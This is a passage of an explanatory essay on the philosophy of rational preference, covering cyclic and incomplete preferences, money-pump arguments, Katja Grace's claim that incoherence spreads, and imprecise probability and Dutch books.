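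The first premise generalises from Savage's experience, but other people report different experiences. In Edward's example, the philosopher Johanna Thoma is choosing between three apartments. Apartment A has 40 square metres, a garden view and a 5-minute commute. B has 70 square metres, a view of a lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute. C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute. She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its commute and view. She can set out all three preferences and her reasons for them without any of the preferences disappearing.

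In longer cycles, it is hard to say which preference to give up. Warren Quinn imagined a patient attached to a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. In Edward's version, the patient receives £10,000 for each step up and cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so they prefer every setting to the one below it. Yet they would rather be at 0 than at 1,000 with all the money. If Savage is right, at least one of these 1,001 preferences is not real, but each step looks just like the next. The patient may well feel Savage's discomfort, which is a reason to revise something but isn't evidence that any particular preference was missing all along.

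### Davidson on attributing preferences

Davidson, one of the three philosophers who published the first money pump in 1955, later took a broader view of coherence. In a 1985 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004), he imagines arguing with someone who wants to rent a house. This person prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each difference in cost is fairly small. But they prefer the small house to the large one, because $400 more is too much.

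Davidson objects that whichever house they choose, they will like another one better. They reply that they would take the large house if all three were available, and that they prefer the small house to the large one only when the medium one is not on offer. Davidson admits he might have trouble explaining why this is irrational. He could say that a bookie could exploit them, but he thinks that argument depends on many questionable assumptions.

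He concludes that he should never have asked the house-hunter to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone who has preferences already does. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A belief or preference is the attitude it is partly because of its relations to events in the world and to the person's other attitudes.
2. Attitudes cannot lose most of these relations and remain the same attitudes.
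3. Attitudes that stand in these relations largely conform to basic norms of rationality, including those of decision theory.
4. Therefore, anyone who has beliefs and preferences largely conforms to those norms.

For example, a belief that it is about to rain would hardly count as that belief if it didn't tend to make people who want to stay dry take an umbrella.

The way we find out what people want gives another reason to expect coherence. Suppose someone prefers a ticket that wins a book if it rains to a ticket that wins a record if it stays dry. They may think rain is likely, or they may just like the book more. Rabinowicz explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that Ramsey distinguished these explanations by assuming that a person's preferences among gambles satisfy constraints such as transitivity and completeness. Without such constraints, an observer can always save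 a mistaken guess about the person's credences by changing the guess about their desires. Davidson adapted this method to work out what a person's words mean along with their credences and desires.

Davidson requires most, but not all, of a person's attitudes to be coherent. The house-hunter therefore still has all three preferences despite the cycle but, in Davidson's view, has broken a norm that they themselves hold. He considered this a matter of degree. We easily understand small lapses when the person's other attitudes are mostly coherent, but large ones undermine our ability to describe what the person thinks or wants.

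A stricter version would require complete transitivity. Rabinowicz notes that people who compare options pair by pair on several dimensions will probably have intransitive indifferences. One response is to work out a person's preferences from their attitudes as a whole, with transitivity as a fixed constraint. Such an interpreter never attributes cyclic preferences to anyone. If a person's separate comparisons form a cycle, the interpreter concludes that some of them do not express the person's preferences.

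Davidson also distinguishes believing each of two contradictory statements from believing their conjunction. Someone who keeps the two beliefs apart may believe that they are bald and also that they are not, but nobody can believe "I am bald and I am not bald" while recognising that it has the form of a contradiction. Savage's remark suggests something similar for preferences: someone's preferences could form a cycle until they consider them together. But the comparison works only if a cycle is a contradiction, and Thoma's three judgements about apartments do not obviously contradict one another.

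### Piper on genuine preference

Piper tries to show that a cyclical ranking is a contradiction. *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, a chapter of Piper's book, starts from the complaint that the standard notation of decision theory cannot express what is inconsistent about such a ranking. For Piper, preferring one thing to another is more than picking it, because it involves applying the concept of one option ranking above another, and applying it consistently over a series of comparisons. It also involves memory, so if Bertram prefers vegetables to rice, he must remember this when he compares the same rice with beans. If he then prefers rice to beans, he will prefer vegetables to beans.

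Piper's argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is close to a conceptual truth that someone who prefers F to G and G to H prefers F to H.
2. Someone who ranks F above G, G above H, and H above F is therefore not applying the concept of ranking consistently to these options.
3. Someone who does not apply the concept consistently to some options has no genuine preferences among them.
4. Therefore, someone who ranks three options in a circle has no genuine preferences among the three.

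Like Savage, Piper requires coherence only within the triple, but on Piper's view a person who fails this requirement has none of the three preferences. The person can still make circular choices, just as people can utter self-contradictory sentences. Their other preferences are unaffected, whereas some philosophers argue that a single inconsistency makes all options equally good.

| Version | Coherence required | What the incoherent person loses |
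|---|---|---|
| Savage | Within the triple, while the person considers it | At least one of the three preferences |
| Davidson | Most of the person's attitudes | Nothing for an isolated cycle, but possibly every preference if the incoherence is widespread |
| Transitivity as a fixed constraint | All preferences | Any ranking that does not fit |
| Piper | Within the triple | All three preferences |

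Piper's first two premises imply only that the three rankings cannot all be genuine preferences. Piper needs the third premise to show that none of them is. One could defend it by pointing out that the three rankings are on a par, so there is no reason to discard any one rather than another. But this might only mean that nothing determines which one to discard.

The appeal to memory does not help much either. The coffee drinker can remember all three comparisons and explain each one, so any mistake is not due to forgetfulness. Piper has to say that they misapply the concept of ranking, but the drinker may answer that they correctly identified the cup they would rather have in each pair.

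### Preferences as dispositions

One reply to Piper is that preferences explain and predict what people do, and cyclic preferences can do this too. In *Preferences*, Guala understands preferences as dispositions to choose in certain ways given one's beliefs. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Bella Napoli, but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice, but if both believed Vesuvio was open, Tony would go there and Vincent would still go to Bella Napoli.

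Guala describes a car buyer with cyclic preferences. Car X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and then Z. Z is the fastest, followed by X and then Y. Y has the best price, followed by Z and then X. To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and chooses the one that wins on two of the three attributes. The buyer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Anyone who knows this can predict what the buyer will choose from any pair. They can also predict that if the dealer makes X cheaper than Z, the buyer will choose X over Z and the cycle will disappear. These preferences explain the buyer's choices in the same way Tony's preference explains his. If we said the buyer had no preferences among the cars, we would need another word for the stable dispositions these predictions rely on.

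In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles like this in an experiment. Across his five gambles, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell in 25-cent steps from $5 to $4. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes. He selected eight students who seemed inclined to choose this way and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of them showed the cycle he had predicted.

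Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment doesn't show how common such cycles are. But it suggests that some people have them as stable dispositions, since he predicted the pattern from an idea about how people compare gambles, and it persisted over many choices. When he interviewed the students later, most said that people's preferences are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe what they had done. Savage would have expected them to reject at least one of their preferences, and Davidson would have said that they had broken their own norm. Both could be right even if the students had the dispositions during the experiment.

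Piper could accept all this and still deny that the students had genuine preferences, having already granted that people can select things in a circle. Guala uses the word "preference" very broadly. Biologists have found that hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and Guala thinks this is enough for the crabs to have a preference. He also attributes cyclic preferences to a hiring committee that votes on candidates in pairs. Crabs and committees do not apply a concept of ranking, so here Piper and Guala may mean different things by "preference".

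The dispute about the coffee drinker is more than verbal. The drinker is disposed to rank the cups, not just to pick among them, and Gustafsson defines preferences as such dispositions in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The drinker also gives reasons for the rankings and will pay for the higher-ranked cup. Piper's only ground for denying that these rankings are preferences is that the third does not fit the other two, but whether preferences must fit together is the point in dispute.

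### Less determinate preferences

If the coffee drinker has to choose from all three cups, their cyclic preferences do not determine which one they like best. No utility function can represent these preferences either.

This fits a milder reading of Davidson. Lillehammer says in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that we can attribute determinate attitudes to someone who is not perfectly coherent, but only within limits, and that the less coherent the person is, the less determinate their attitudes are. In the drinker's case, the indeterminacy affects only choices that involve all three cups. We know which of any two cups they will choose, and their preference for coffee over tea is as clear as anyone's.

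A more extreme case is a person whose choices between the cups change from minute to minute and don't depend on price or on what the person believes is in each cup. Davidson would find nothing to interpret in these choices, and Guala would find no stable disposition, so both could agree that this person has no preferences among the cups. But a person can have cyclic preferences without choosing in any of these ways.

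### Whether a norm needs violators

Another objection is that if cyclic preferences were impossible, no one could violate a norm against them, just as no one could violate a rule against being a married bachelor. Philosophers who say both that preferences ought to be transitive and that intransitive rankings are not preferences therefore have to explain what purpose the norm serves.

Savage can say that people have cyclic preferences until they notice them, and that the norm requires them to look for cycles and revise their preferences. Piper can say that the norm forbids choosing in a circle or requires people to form genuine preferences. But Piper's norm would then be about choices or thinking, not about which preferences to combine.

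Davidson answers that we can break norms of rationality only because we mostly follow them. He once walked into the house next to his own in Princeton, accepted a drink from his neighbour's wife, and assumed that his own wife had rearranged the furniture. By his own standards he should have considered another explanation much sooner. We can understand the mistake because nearly everything else he believed and did that afternoon made sense. If nothing had, we could not say what he believed, so we could not say he had made a mistake.

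This answers the objection because the norm forbids isolated lapses, which are possible even though nobody could violate all the norms at once. However, the answer works only because Davidson accepts that incoherent preferences exist. It does not help someone who thinks that attitudes cannot be preferences if they form a cycle.

It is also doubtful that Davidson's argument makes transitivity a norm for everyone. Davidson's father, when accused of contradicting himself, sometimes replied that he would if he wanted to, and the house-hunter has a similar attitude to decision theory. Davidson responds that neither of them can opt out of the basic norms. But he also says that there is no definite list of these norms, and that the background of rationality can take various forms.

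The house-hunter could be quite intelligible even with cyclic preferences. They act on their preferences, would rather pay less for the same house, and presumably form sensible beliefs about what is on the market. Davidson's argument shows that they must share many of our norms, but not that transitivity must be one of them. If transitivity need not be, someone who deliberately rejects it can have cyclic preferences without breaking any of their own norms.

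### Redescribing the options

The house-hunter could also deny that there is a cycle. They prefer the small house to the large one only when the medium one is unavailable, so they might say that "the large house when I could have had the medium one" and "the large house when I couldn't" are different options. The danger is that defences like this make everyone coherent whatever they choose.

One such defence appeals to changes of mind. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper describes Cyril, who chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. An interpreter who wants to treat Cyril as coherent can always infer that he had changed his mind about the first two choices by the time he made the third, so no behaviour could show that he violates transitivity. The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed this as a quibble in 1954. He said experiments on choice would be meaningless, and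 the whole theory of choice empty, unless we assume that tastes stay constant during the experiment. Piper thinks this doesn't follow as obviously as Edwards supposed.

Redescription works even if tastes stay constant. Suppose the coffee drinker includes the rejected cup in the description of each outcome:

| Cups on offer | What the drinker takes | What the drinker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One or two lumps | One instead of two | Two instead of one |
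| Two or three lumps | Two instead of three | Three instead of two |
| Three lumps or one | Three instead of one | One instead of three |

There are now six outcomes, and none appears in more than one row. If each outcome in the middle column has a utility of 1 and each outcome in the last column has a utility of 0, the drinker maximises utility in every choice. The same method works for any pattern of choices, because the description of an outcome can always include the available alternatives. The axioms then rule out no pattern of choices, and the claim that everyone with preferences is coherent is true only because nothing counts as incoherence.

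### Which differences between outcomes count

The philosopher John Broome responded to this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) by proposing that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores Maurice and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

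If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes. Maurice's ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward, which is transitive. The coffee drinker has no similar defence. It is hard to see why anyone should care whether the other cup had two lumps or three, so "one lump instead of two" and "one lump instead of three" are the same outcome, and the preferences are cyclic again.

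Gustafsson adopts a similar rule in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He uses it to deal with preferences that no choice could reveal. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". This completes a cycle, but nobody could offer him that choice, because the offer would make mountaineering another alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such. The outcome is therefore just "staying at home without being a coward". Someone could offer him that as an alternative to mountaineering, so a money pump is possible again.

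The rule seems to have trouble with differences too small to notice. If rationality requires the drinker who cares only about taste to be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump would then be the same outcome as three, although the drinker can taste the difference. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three but not between two and three. Rationality therefore doesn't require indifference between one lump and two.

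Both rules depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, such as the judgement that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about whether Rome was available. These judgements do not follow from logic. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake, and acknowledges that this is a substantial restriction on what people can rationally prefer and a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory. Broome used the need for such judgements to argue against the view, associated with David Hume, that reason can require our preferences to be consistent but cannot require us to have particular ones. Unless reason sometimes requires indifference between two outcomes, people can redescribe every cycle until it disappears. But such a requirement restricts what we may prefer as well as how our preferences fit together.

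Some of these judgements are easier to accept than others. Few people would defend caring about which other cup was on the tray. But a polite guest may refuse the largest slice of cake and take the same slice when a larger one is on the plate, which seems a reasonable way to avoid being greedy. The house-hunter gives no such explanation for why the medium house should matter, but Davidson could not easily say what was wrong with letting it matter.

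In many cases we can avoid judging what people should care about by asking what they do care about. Suppose the coffee drinker says that once they have a cup with one lump, they don't mind whether the other cup had two lumps or three, and that the same is true of the other cups. By their own account, "one instead of two" is then exactly as good as "one instead of three". This is enough to restore the cycle:

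one instead of two ≻ two instead of one ∼ two instead of three ≻ three instead of two ∼ three instead of one ≻ one instead of three ∼ one instead of two,

where ∼ means indifference. The drinker violates transitivity whatever anyone else thinks is worth caring about. But this test does not catch people who sincerely care which cup was left on the tray. To call them incoherent, we have to agree with Broome and Gustafsson that some differences are not worth caring about. Otherwise their preferences are coherent, however odd they may seem.

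## Whether one inconsistency spreads to every preference

If the coffee drinker does have cyclic preferences, the cycle might undermine all of the drinker's other preferences. In June 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, suggested that someone who is even slightly incoherent may implicitly place equal value on a large class of things, and perhaps on everything.

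### Two prices for an apple

Grace imagines an agent who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If (a, m) is a holding of a apples and m dollars, the two exchange rates are:

(a, m) ∼ (a + 1, m − 1)

(a, m) ∼ (a + 1, m − 2)

An agent with $100 and no apples is willing to buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1:

(0, 100) ∼ (1, 98) ∼ (0, 99)

If indifference is transitive, $100 is as good as $99. The same two trades make any other sum as good as that sum less a dollar. Buying an apple at $1 and selling it at $2 gains a dollar instead. If the agent buys two apples at $1 each and sells one for $2, they have an extra apple and the same money as before. As long as they can go into debt, they can reach any whole number of apples and dollars through swaps that they consider even.

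The inconsistency affects other goods too. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to the way a contradiction implies every statement in classical logic. From "it is raining" we can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". If we also accept "it is not raining", it follows that the moon is made of cheese.

Grace also noticed that slightly incoherent people do not seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that people with inconsistent beliefs do not think they believe everything. Grace suspected that incoherence could sometimes be confined to one region, but had not worked this out.

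### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that both exchange rates hold at every level of wealth. A hungry person who would pay $2 for a first apple and $1 for a sixth is not inconsistent, because the two prices apply to different holdings. A real inconsistency spreads only across the levels of wealth where both rates apply. Suppose an apple is always worth $1 to someone, but is also worth $2 when their total wealth, counting each apple as a dollar, is below $10. Every sum from $1 to $10 is then equally good to them, but $11 is still better than $10, and $12 is better than $11.

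The derivation also assumes that indifference is transitive. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates this assumption but still cares how sweet their coffee is.

The agent with two prices for an apple presumably prefers $100 to $99. This preference and the two indifferences together violate transitivity, so the derivation uses an axiom to work out the preferences of someone who violates it. Even if rationality requires transitivity, the agent isn't committed to the conclusion, because transitivity only forbids having all three attitudes at once. The agent can satisfy it by giving up one of the exchange rates and continuing to prefer more money, just as people who find a contradiction in their beliefs usually drop one of them instead of inferring arbitrary claims from it. Someone who rejects transitivity altogether has even less reason to accept the conclusion.

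Another problem with calling the agent indifferent between everything is that it would make them coherent. Someone indifferent between everything would satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Nobody could exploit them, because losing money would not make them worse off by their own standards.

The derivation does show that someone who always accepts both swaps could go from $100 to $1 without making a trade they object to. But the same person would refuse to give away $99. If preferences are dispositions to rank options when comparing them, this refusal shows that the person prefers $100 to $1, even if a series of trades could leave them with $1.

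Also, someone who would accept either $1 or $2 for an apple may not be indifferent in both cases. Since an extra dollar does not break the tie, they may instead have a preferential gap between the apple and any sum in that range. We then can't infer how they rank the sums themselves, because two options can each be unranked against a third without being equally good.

### Strict preferences in both directions

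A cycle of strict preferences can spread without any indifference. Suppose the coffee drinker will pay 10 cents for each step of the cycle, however much money they have. They start with one lump of sugar (A) and $30. They trade this for three lumps (C) and $29.90, then for two lumps (B) and $29.80, then for A and $29.70. After 100 rounds they have A and no money, and they preferred each new holding to the one before.

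Yet the drinker also prefers A with $30 to A with nothing, so chains of strict preference run both up and down through every level of wealth. Applying transitivity to all these preferences would make A with $30 both strictly better and strictly worse than A with nothing, which is impossible. Treating the drinker as indifferent between all the options would not reconcile the preferences either, because they are all strict. The drinker has to give up some of them to become coherent.

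This version depends on the drinker paying the same sum at every level of wealth. A drinker who needs $5 for the bus home and never spends any of that $5 on a better cup can go from $30 down to $5 but no lower. No chain of preferences leads from $5 or more to less than $5, so the drinker's preference for having the bus fare is unaffected.

### A contained cycle

The cycle does not spread at all if the drinker has only five options and money is not involved. Suppose they prefer hot chocolate to every cup of coffee, every cup of coffee to tap water, and hot chocolate to tap water. The three coffees still form a cycle, but no chain of preferences leads from a coffee up past the hot chocolate or from the water up to a coffee. If we group the coffees together, the result is a clear order:

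hot chocolate ≻ {A, B, C} ≻ tap water

Only three of the ten possible comparisons belong to the cycle. The drinker will choose hot chocolate if it is available, and will choose any of the coffees over water if it isn't.

The same method works for any finite set of options in which every pair is ranked. Two options belong in one cluster if chains of weak preference run between them in both directions. The clusters cannot form a cycle, because two clusters linked by chains in both directions would be a single cluster. The clusters therefore have a clear order from best to worst. In Grace's example, all the holdings belong to one cluster. How far an inconsistency spreads depends on how many options its cluster contains.

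Putting a price on the coffees can enlarge their cluster. Suppose the drinker has $30 and will again pay 10 cents for each step of the cycle. They prefer A with $30 to water with $30, and water with $30 to A with no money. But they can also go from A with $30 to A with no money by paying for one step after another, and they prefer the result of each step to what they had before. The water is now part of the cycle.

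One reader of Grace's argument suggested that people might keep an inconsistency from spreading by refusing to trade between sacred and secular values, or by allowing trade in only one direction. This would work as long as no series of trades led back, because goods belong to the same cluster only if chains of trades connect them in both directions. But few goods are completely isolated from money in this way.

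People may also be able to tell better from worse within a cluster. All 1,001 settings of Warren Quinn's electrical device belong to one cycle, but the patient can still judge that some settings are tolerable and others terrible. Chrisoula Andreou argues that such "appraisal categories" can have a clear order even when preferences are cyclic. As Thoma explains Andreou's view, it is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in a worse category than one could have reached, unless something unexpected happens. The patient should therefore stop before the pain becomes terrible, even though they prefer each setting to the one below it. Thoma notes that this rule evaluates a whole series of choices, which conflicts with the common view that rationality only constrains people at each moment.

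### Repairing preferences with beliefs about what is better

According to another argument, indifference can spread when people try to remove a cycle from their preferences. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) considers someone who wants to make intransitive preferences transitive and believes that some options really are better than others. If two conditions hold and there are infinitely many options, this person ends up indifferent between all but two of them. Nissan-Rozen proves the underlying theorem for moral choices in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)* (2011).

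The agent has a credence q(X > Y) that X is better than Y, and their repaired preferences must satisfy Savage's axioms, including transitivity. The two conditions are:

1. The agent prefers one act to another exactly when they think it more likely to be the better act, and is indifferent exactly when they think each is equally likely to be better.
2. The agent's credence that one act is better than another equals their credence that it will have the better outcome.

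Nissan-Rozen's example is a choice among three acts that will lead to 100, 200 or 400 deaths, depending on which of three states of the world is actual.

| Act | Deaths in state 1 (probability 4/9) | Deaths in state 2 (probability 3/9) | Deaths in state 3 (probability 2/9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

Suppose the agent is certain that fewer deaths are better. Act 1 has a better outcome than act 2 in states 2 and 3, whose combined probability is 5/9. Act 2 is better than act 3 in state 1 and worse in state 2, so it is more likely to be better than worse. Act 3 is better than act 1 in state 2 and worse in state 3, so it is also more likely to be better than worse. The two conditions therefore lead the agent to prefer act 1 to act 2, act 2 to act 3, and act 3 to act 1.

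According to the theorem, the agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and both conditions only if, for any three outcomes where they prefer A to B and B to C,

q(A > C) = q(A > B) + q(B > C) − ½.

Someone who is certain of all three comparisons violates this equation, because the right-hand side is 1½. They could stay certain that 100 deaths are better than 400 and lower their other two credences to ¾. This restores transitivity but leaves them only 75% confident that 100 deaths are better than 200, even though they have learned nothing that makes this less likely.

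The equation means that the amounts by which credences exceed ½ add up along a ranking. Since no credence can be higher than 1, their total cannot exceed ½. With n outcomes, the credences for neighbouring pairs therefore cannot all be higher than n/(2(n − 1)). This limit is ¾ for three outcomes, ⅔ for four and 0.505 for 101. As n grows, it approaches ½, the credence at which the agent is indifferent. But the credence for the best outcome over the worst can still be 1.

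An agent with infinitely many options can still strictly prefer each one to the next, rather than being indifferent between nearly all of them. The limit prevents the credences for all neighbouring pairs from being high at once, but each can still be above ½. For example, the credences could be ¾, then ⅝, then 9/16, with the excess over ½ halving each time so that the total excess never reaches ½. The theorem does imply that agents with many options can be confident about very few of the comparisons between neighbours.

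Even this depends on the two conditions, which take into account how likely an act is to be better but not how much better it might be. Act 1 has the lowest expected number of deaths, at 200, compared with about 211 for act 3 and 267 for act 2. But after the repair that lowers two credences to ¾, the agent prefers act 3. They could instead lower the credence that 100 deaths are better than 200 to ⅔, and the credence that 200 are better than 400 to ⅚. They would then rank the acts by expected deaths, but only because the credences would now measure how much worse one outcome is than another. Someone can be certain that 100 deaths are better than 200 and still think that the difference between 200 and 400 matters more.

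The first condition reflects a demand that moral theories should not require people to act against what they believe is probably right. Nissan-Rozen does not consider the condition a principle of rationality and accepts that one could reasonably relax it, but is reluctant to do so. Without it, the theorem gives no reason to think that removing a cycle leads to widespread indifference.

### Why become more coherent instead of less?

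Grace also challenges the usual reason for removing a cycle. Defenders of money-pump arguments point out that the coffee drinker ends up with the same cup and 10 cents less. Grace replies that this loss is equivalent to a series of swaps the drinker considered improvements, and asks why the loss should count as a reason to reform when the improvements do not. If incoherent agents can justify valuing anything at any amount, they can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

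One reply to Grace uses a choice between sets of plates. Set A has five lovely plates, set B has the same five and ten ugly ones, and set C has five plates of acceptable quality. Someone might prefer B to A because it has more plates, C to B because its average quality is higher, and A to C for the same reason. If they start with A and pay 25 cents for each swap, they end up with A again and 75 cents less. Each swap gave them more plates or a higher average quality, but the whole series gave them neither. They can therefore do better by avoiding such a series, without giving up anything they wanted.

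This is a good answer for people whose preferences cycle because they have several aims that each make sense on their own. Once they have the same plates again, wanting to keep the 75 cents does not conflict with any of those aims. The answer is less convincing for someone who simply prefers each option to the next and values the swaps for their own sake. Carlsmith is not satisfied with either avoiding money pumps or a basic preference for coherence as a reason to make one's values more systematic.

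Other replies explain why agents might become more coherent without showing that they ought to. One commenter argued that creatures that go in circles endlessly waste energy and tend to lose out to creatures that do not. Another thought that coherence takes effort and is mainly useful in adverse situations.

Three months before asking why incoherent agents should reform, Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that agents, including artificial ones, face some pressure to become coherent. Agents may want to stop wasting what they value, their makers may want to correct them, and coherent competitors may have an advantage. In Grace's example, an artificial assistant buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to include morning classes, and then saves $1 by restricting it to evenings. The person pays an extra dollar a week and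 still cannot attend the morning classes.

If the assistant wants a better membership and more money for its user, it has a reason to change how it weighs them, although an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. Grace expects such changes to make agents less conflicted without making their aims very different. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. Grace assumes that incoherent agents would want to reform, but acknowledges in a note that this is not clear by the agents' own standards.

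Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. In the discussion of Grace's post, Shah agreed that the argument works for agents that already care about something, but denied that intelligence alone implies caring about anything. Richard Ngo objected that nobody has adequately explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to health points in a video game, which have some connection to real health but would not help anyone design an artificial liver.

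The pressure towards coherence may also be weak. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for this pressure to change an agent without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, respond by wanting to become coherent instead of concluding that losing money is good, and be able to change its own preferences. *Agency and Coherence* adds that machine-learning models usually train alone, where they face less pressure than they would among coherent agents that try to exploit them.

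Agents can also protect themselves without becoming coherent. The commenter romeostevensit suggested that an agent facing a particular money pump might adopt an easy way to avoid it, which would reduce the pressure to change anything else. For example, the coffee drinker could refuse to pay for any cup they have already had that day. This rule would defeat the standard money pump and leave all three of their cyclic preferences intact.

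## What remains when some options are left unranked

Unlike the coffee drinker, whose cyclic preferences cannot fit into any ranking, a person who will not rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album has too few preferences to complete one. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1962 description of completeness as "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought that it misdescribes real people, as the other axioms do, but is also hard to accept as an ideal. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler also argued against treating completeness as a requirement of rationality. Defenders of completeness often reply that people have to choose something in the end. That may be a reason to assume completeness in a theory of consistent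 choice, but it is a poor one in a theory of tastes, since people recognise indecision in themselves and others.

### Utility functions that must all agree

In Aumann's example, which Gustafsson retells in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. They prefer cocoa to a lottery that will probably give them coffee, but prefer the lottery if it will probably give them tea. Between these cases, there may be a range of chances of tea over which they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent, rather than an exact chance at which they are indifferent.

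If this person satisfied all four axioms, the chance of tea that made the lottery exactly as good as cocoa would be the utility of cocoa, with tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Since no such chance exists, no single number will do. Suppose the gap runs from 40% to 60%. We can then describe the person with a set U of utility functions, each of which assigns 1 to tea, 0 to coffee and some number from 0.4 to 0.6 to cocoa. The person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function agrees:

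X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o) for every u in U.

The table gives the expected utility of five options on the two most extreme functions. The other functions give values in between, so if one option has a higher expected utility than another on both extreme functions, it does on all the others too.

| Option | Value if cocoa is 0.4 | Value if cocoa is 0.6 | Compared with cocoa |
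|---|---|---|---|
| 70% tea, 30% coffee | 0.70 | 0.70 | Better |
| 55% tea, 45% coffee | 0.55 | 0.55 | Unranked |
| 50% tea, 50% coffee | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unranked |
| 30% tea, 70% coffee | 0.30 | 0.30 | Worse |
| 90% cocoa, 10% tea | 0.46 | 0.64 | Better |

The person prefers a 55% chance of tea to a 50% chance, although they rank neither against cocoa. The last row shows why a range of values for each option would not be enough. The ranges for the mixture (0.46 to 0.64) and cocoa (0.4 to 0.6) overlap, but every function assigns the mixture a higher value than cocoa, so the person prefers the mixture.

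These preferences form a partial order, a ranking that is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. A partial order can still determine a choice. If all five options and plain cocoa were available, the person would take the 70% chance of tea, which every function puts first. Without that option, they could still eliminate three of the remaining five, leaving only the 55% chance of tea and the mixture of cocoa and tea, which are unranked relative to each other.

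Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of this kind exists for any preferences over lotteries that satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. Aumann had earlier shown only that a single function can give X a higher number than Y whenever X ≻ Y. That function also assigns numbers to unranked options, so nobody could tell from the numbers which options are unranked.

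As in the drinks example, each function in the set weighs everything the person cares about, not just one of their aims. The functions differ only over what the person finds hard to settle. If someone who cares about both cake and human life had one function that counted only cake, they could not rank preventing the Holocaust above a piece of cake. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses this comparison to criticise Pareto optimisation, which eliminates an option only when another is at least as good for every objective and better for at least one.

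### Sets of priors

Bewley, an economist, applied the same idea to belief in the 1980s. His agent has one utility function but a set of priors, and prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior. He also assumed that the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. Beliefs and values can also be unsettled together. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtains a set of expected utilities. At least one of these combines a probability distribution with an ordinary utility function.

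Suppose someone's credence in rain runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and they value every dollar equally. The table shows what a $1 bet on rain is worth to them at three prices.

| Price | Value of buying | Value of selling | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 10 to 30 cents | −30 to −10 cents | Buy |
| 50 cents | −10 to 10 cents | −10 to 10 cents | May do neither |
| 70 cents | −30 to −10 cents | 10 to 30 cents | Sell |

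An agent who leaves some options unranked might buy a bet on rain below 40 cents and sell it above 60, but need do neither in between. The agent then has no betting quotient for rain, because there is no single price at which they would be willing to take either side.

No bookie can make a Dutch book against this person if they accept only bets whose expected value is zero or more on every one of their priors. The proof of the converse Dutch book theorem needs only one prior on which all the accepted bets have an expected value of zero or more, and any of this person's priors meets that condition, such as the one that gives rain a probability of 0.5.

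Peter Walley, who set out the theory of imprecise probability in a 1991 book, showed that the condition is also necessary. Buying and selling prices avoid a sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution fits between them. The person above will pay up to 40 cents for a bet on rain and up to 40 cents for a bet against it. The total of 80 cents is less than the $1 that one of the bets must return. Someone who would pay 40 cents for the first and 65 cents for the second faces a sure loss, because no probability of rain is both at least 0.4 and at most 0.35. In the geometry of the Dutch book theorem, an agent with separate buying and selling prices is represented by a region instead of a point, and a bookie can exploit the agent only if the region contains no coherent points.

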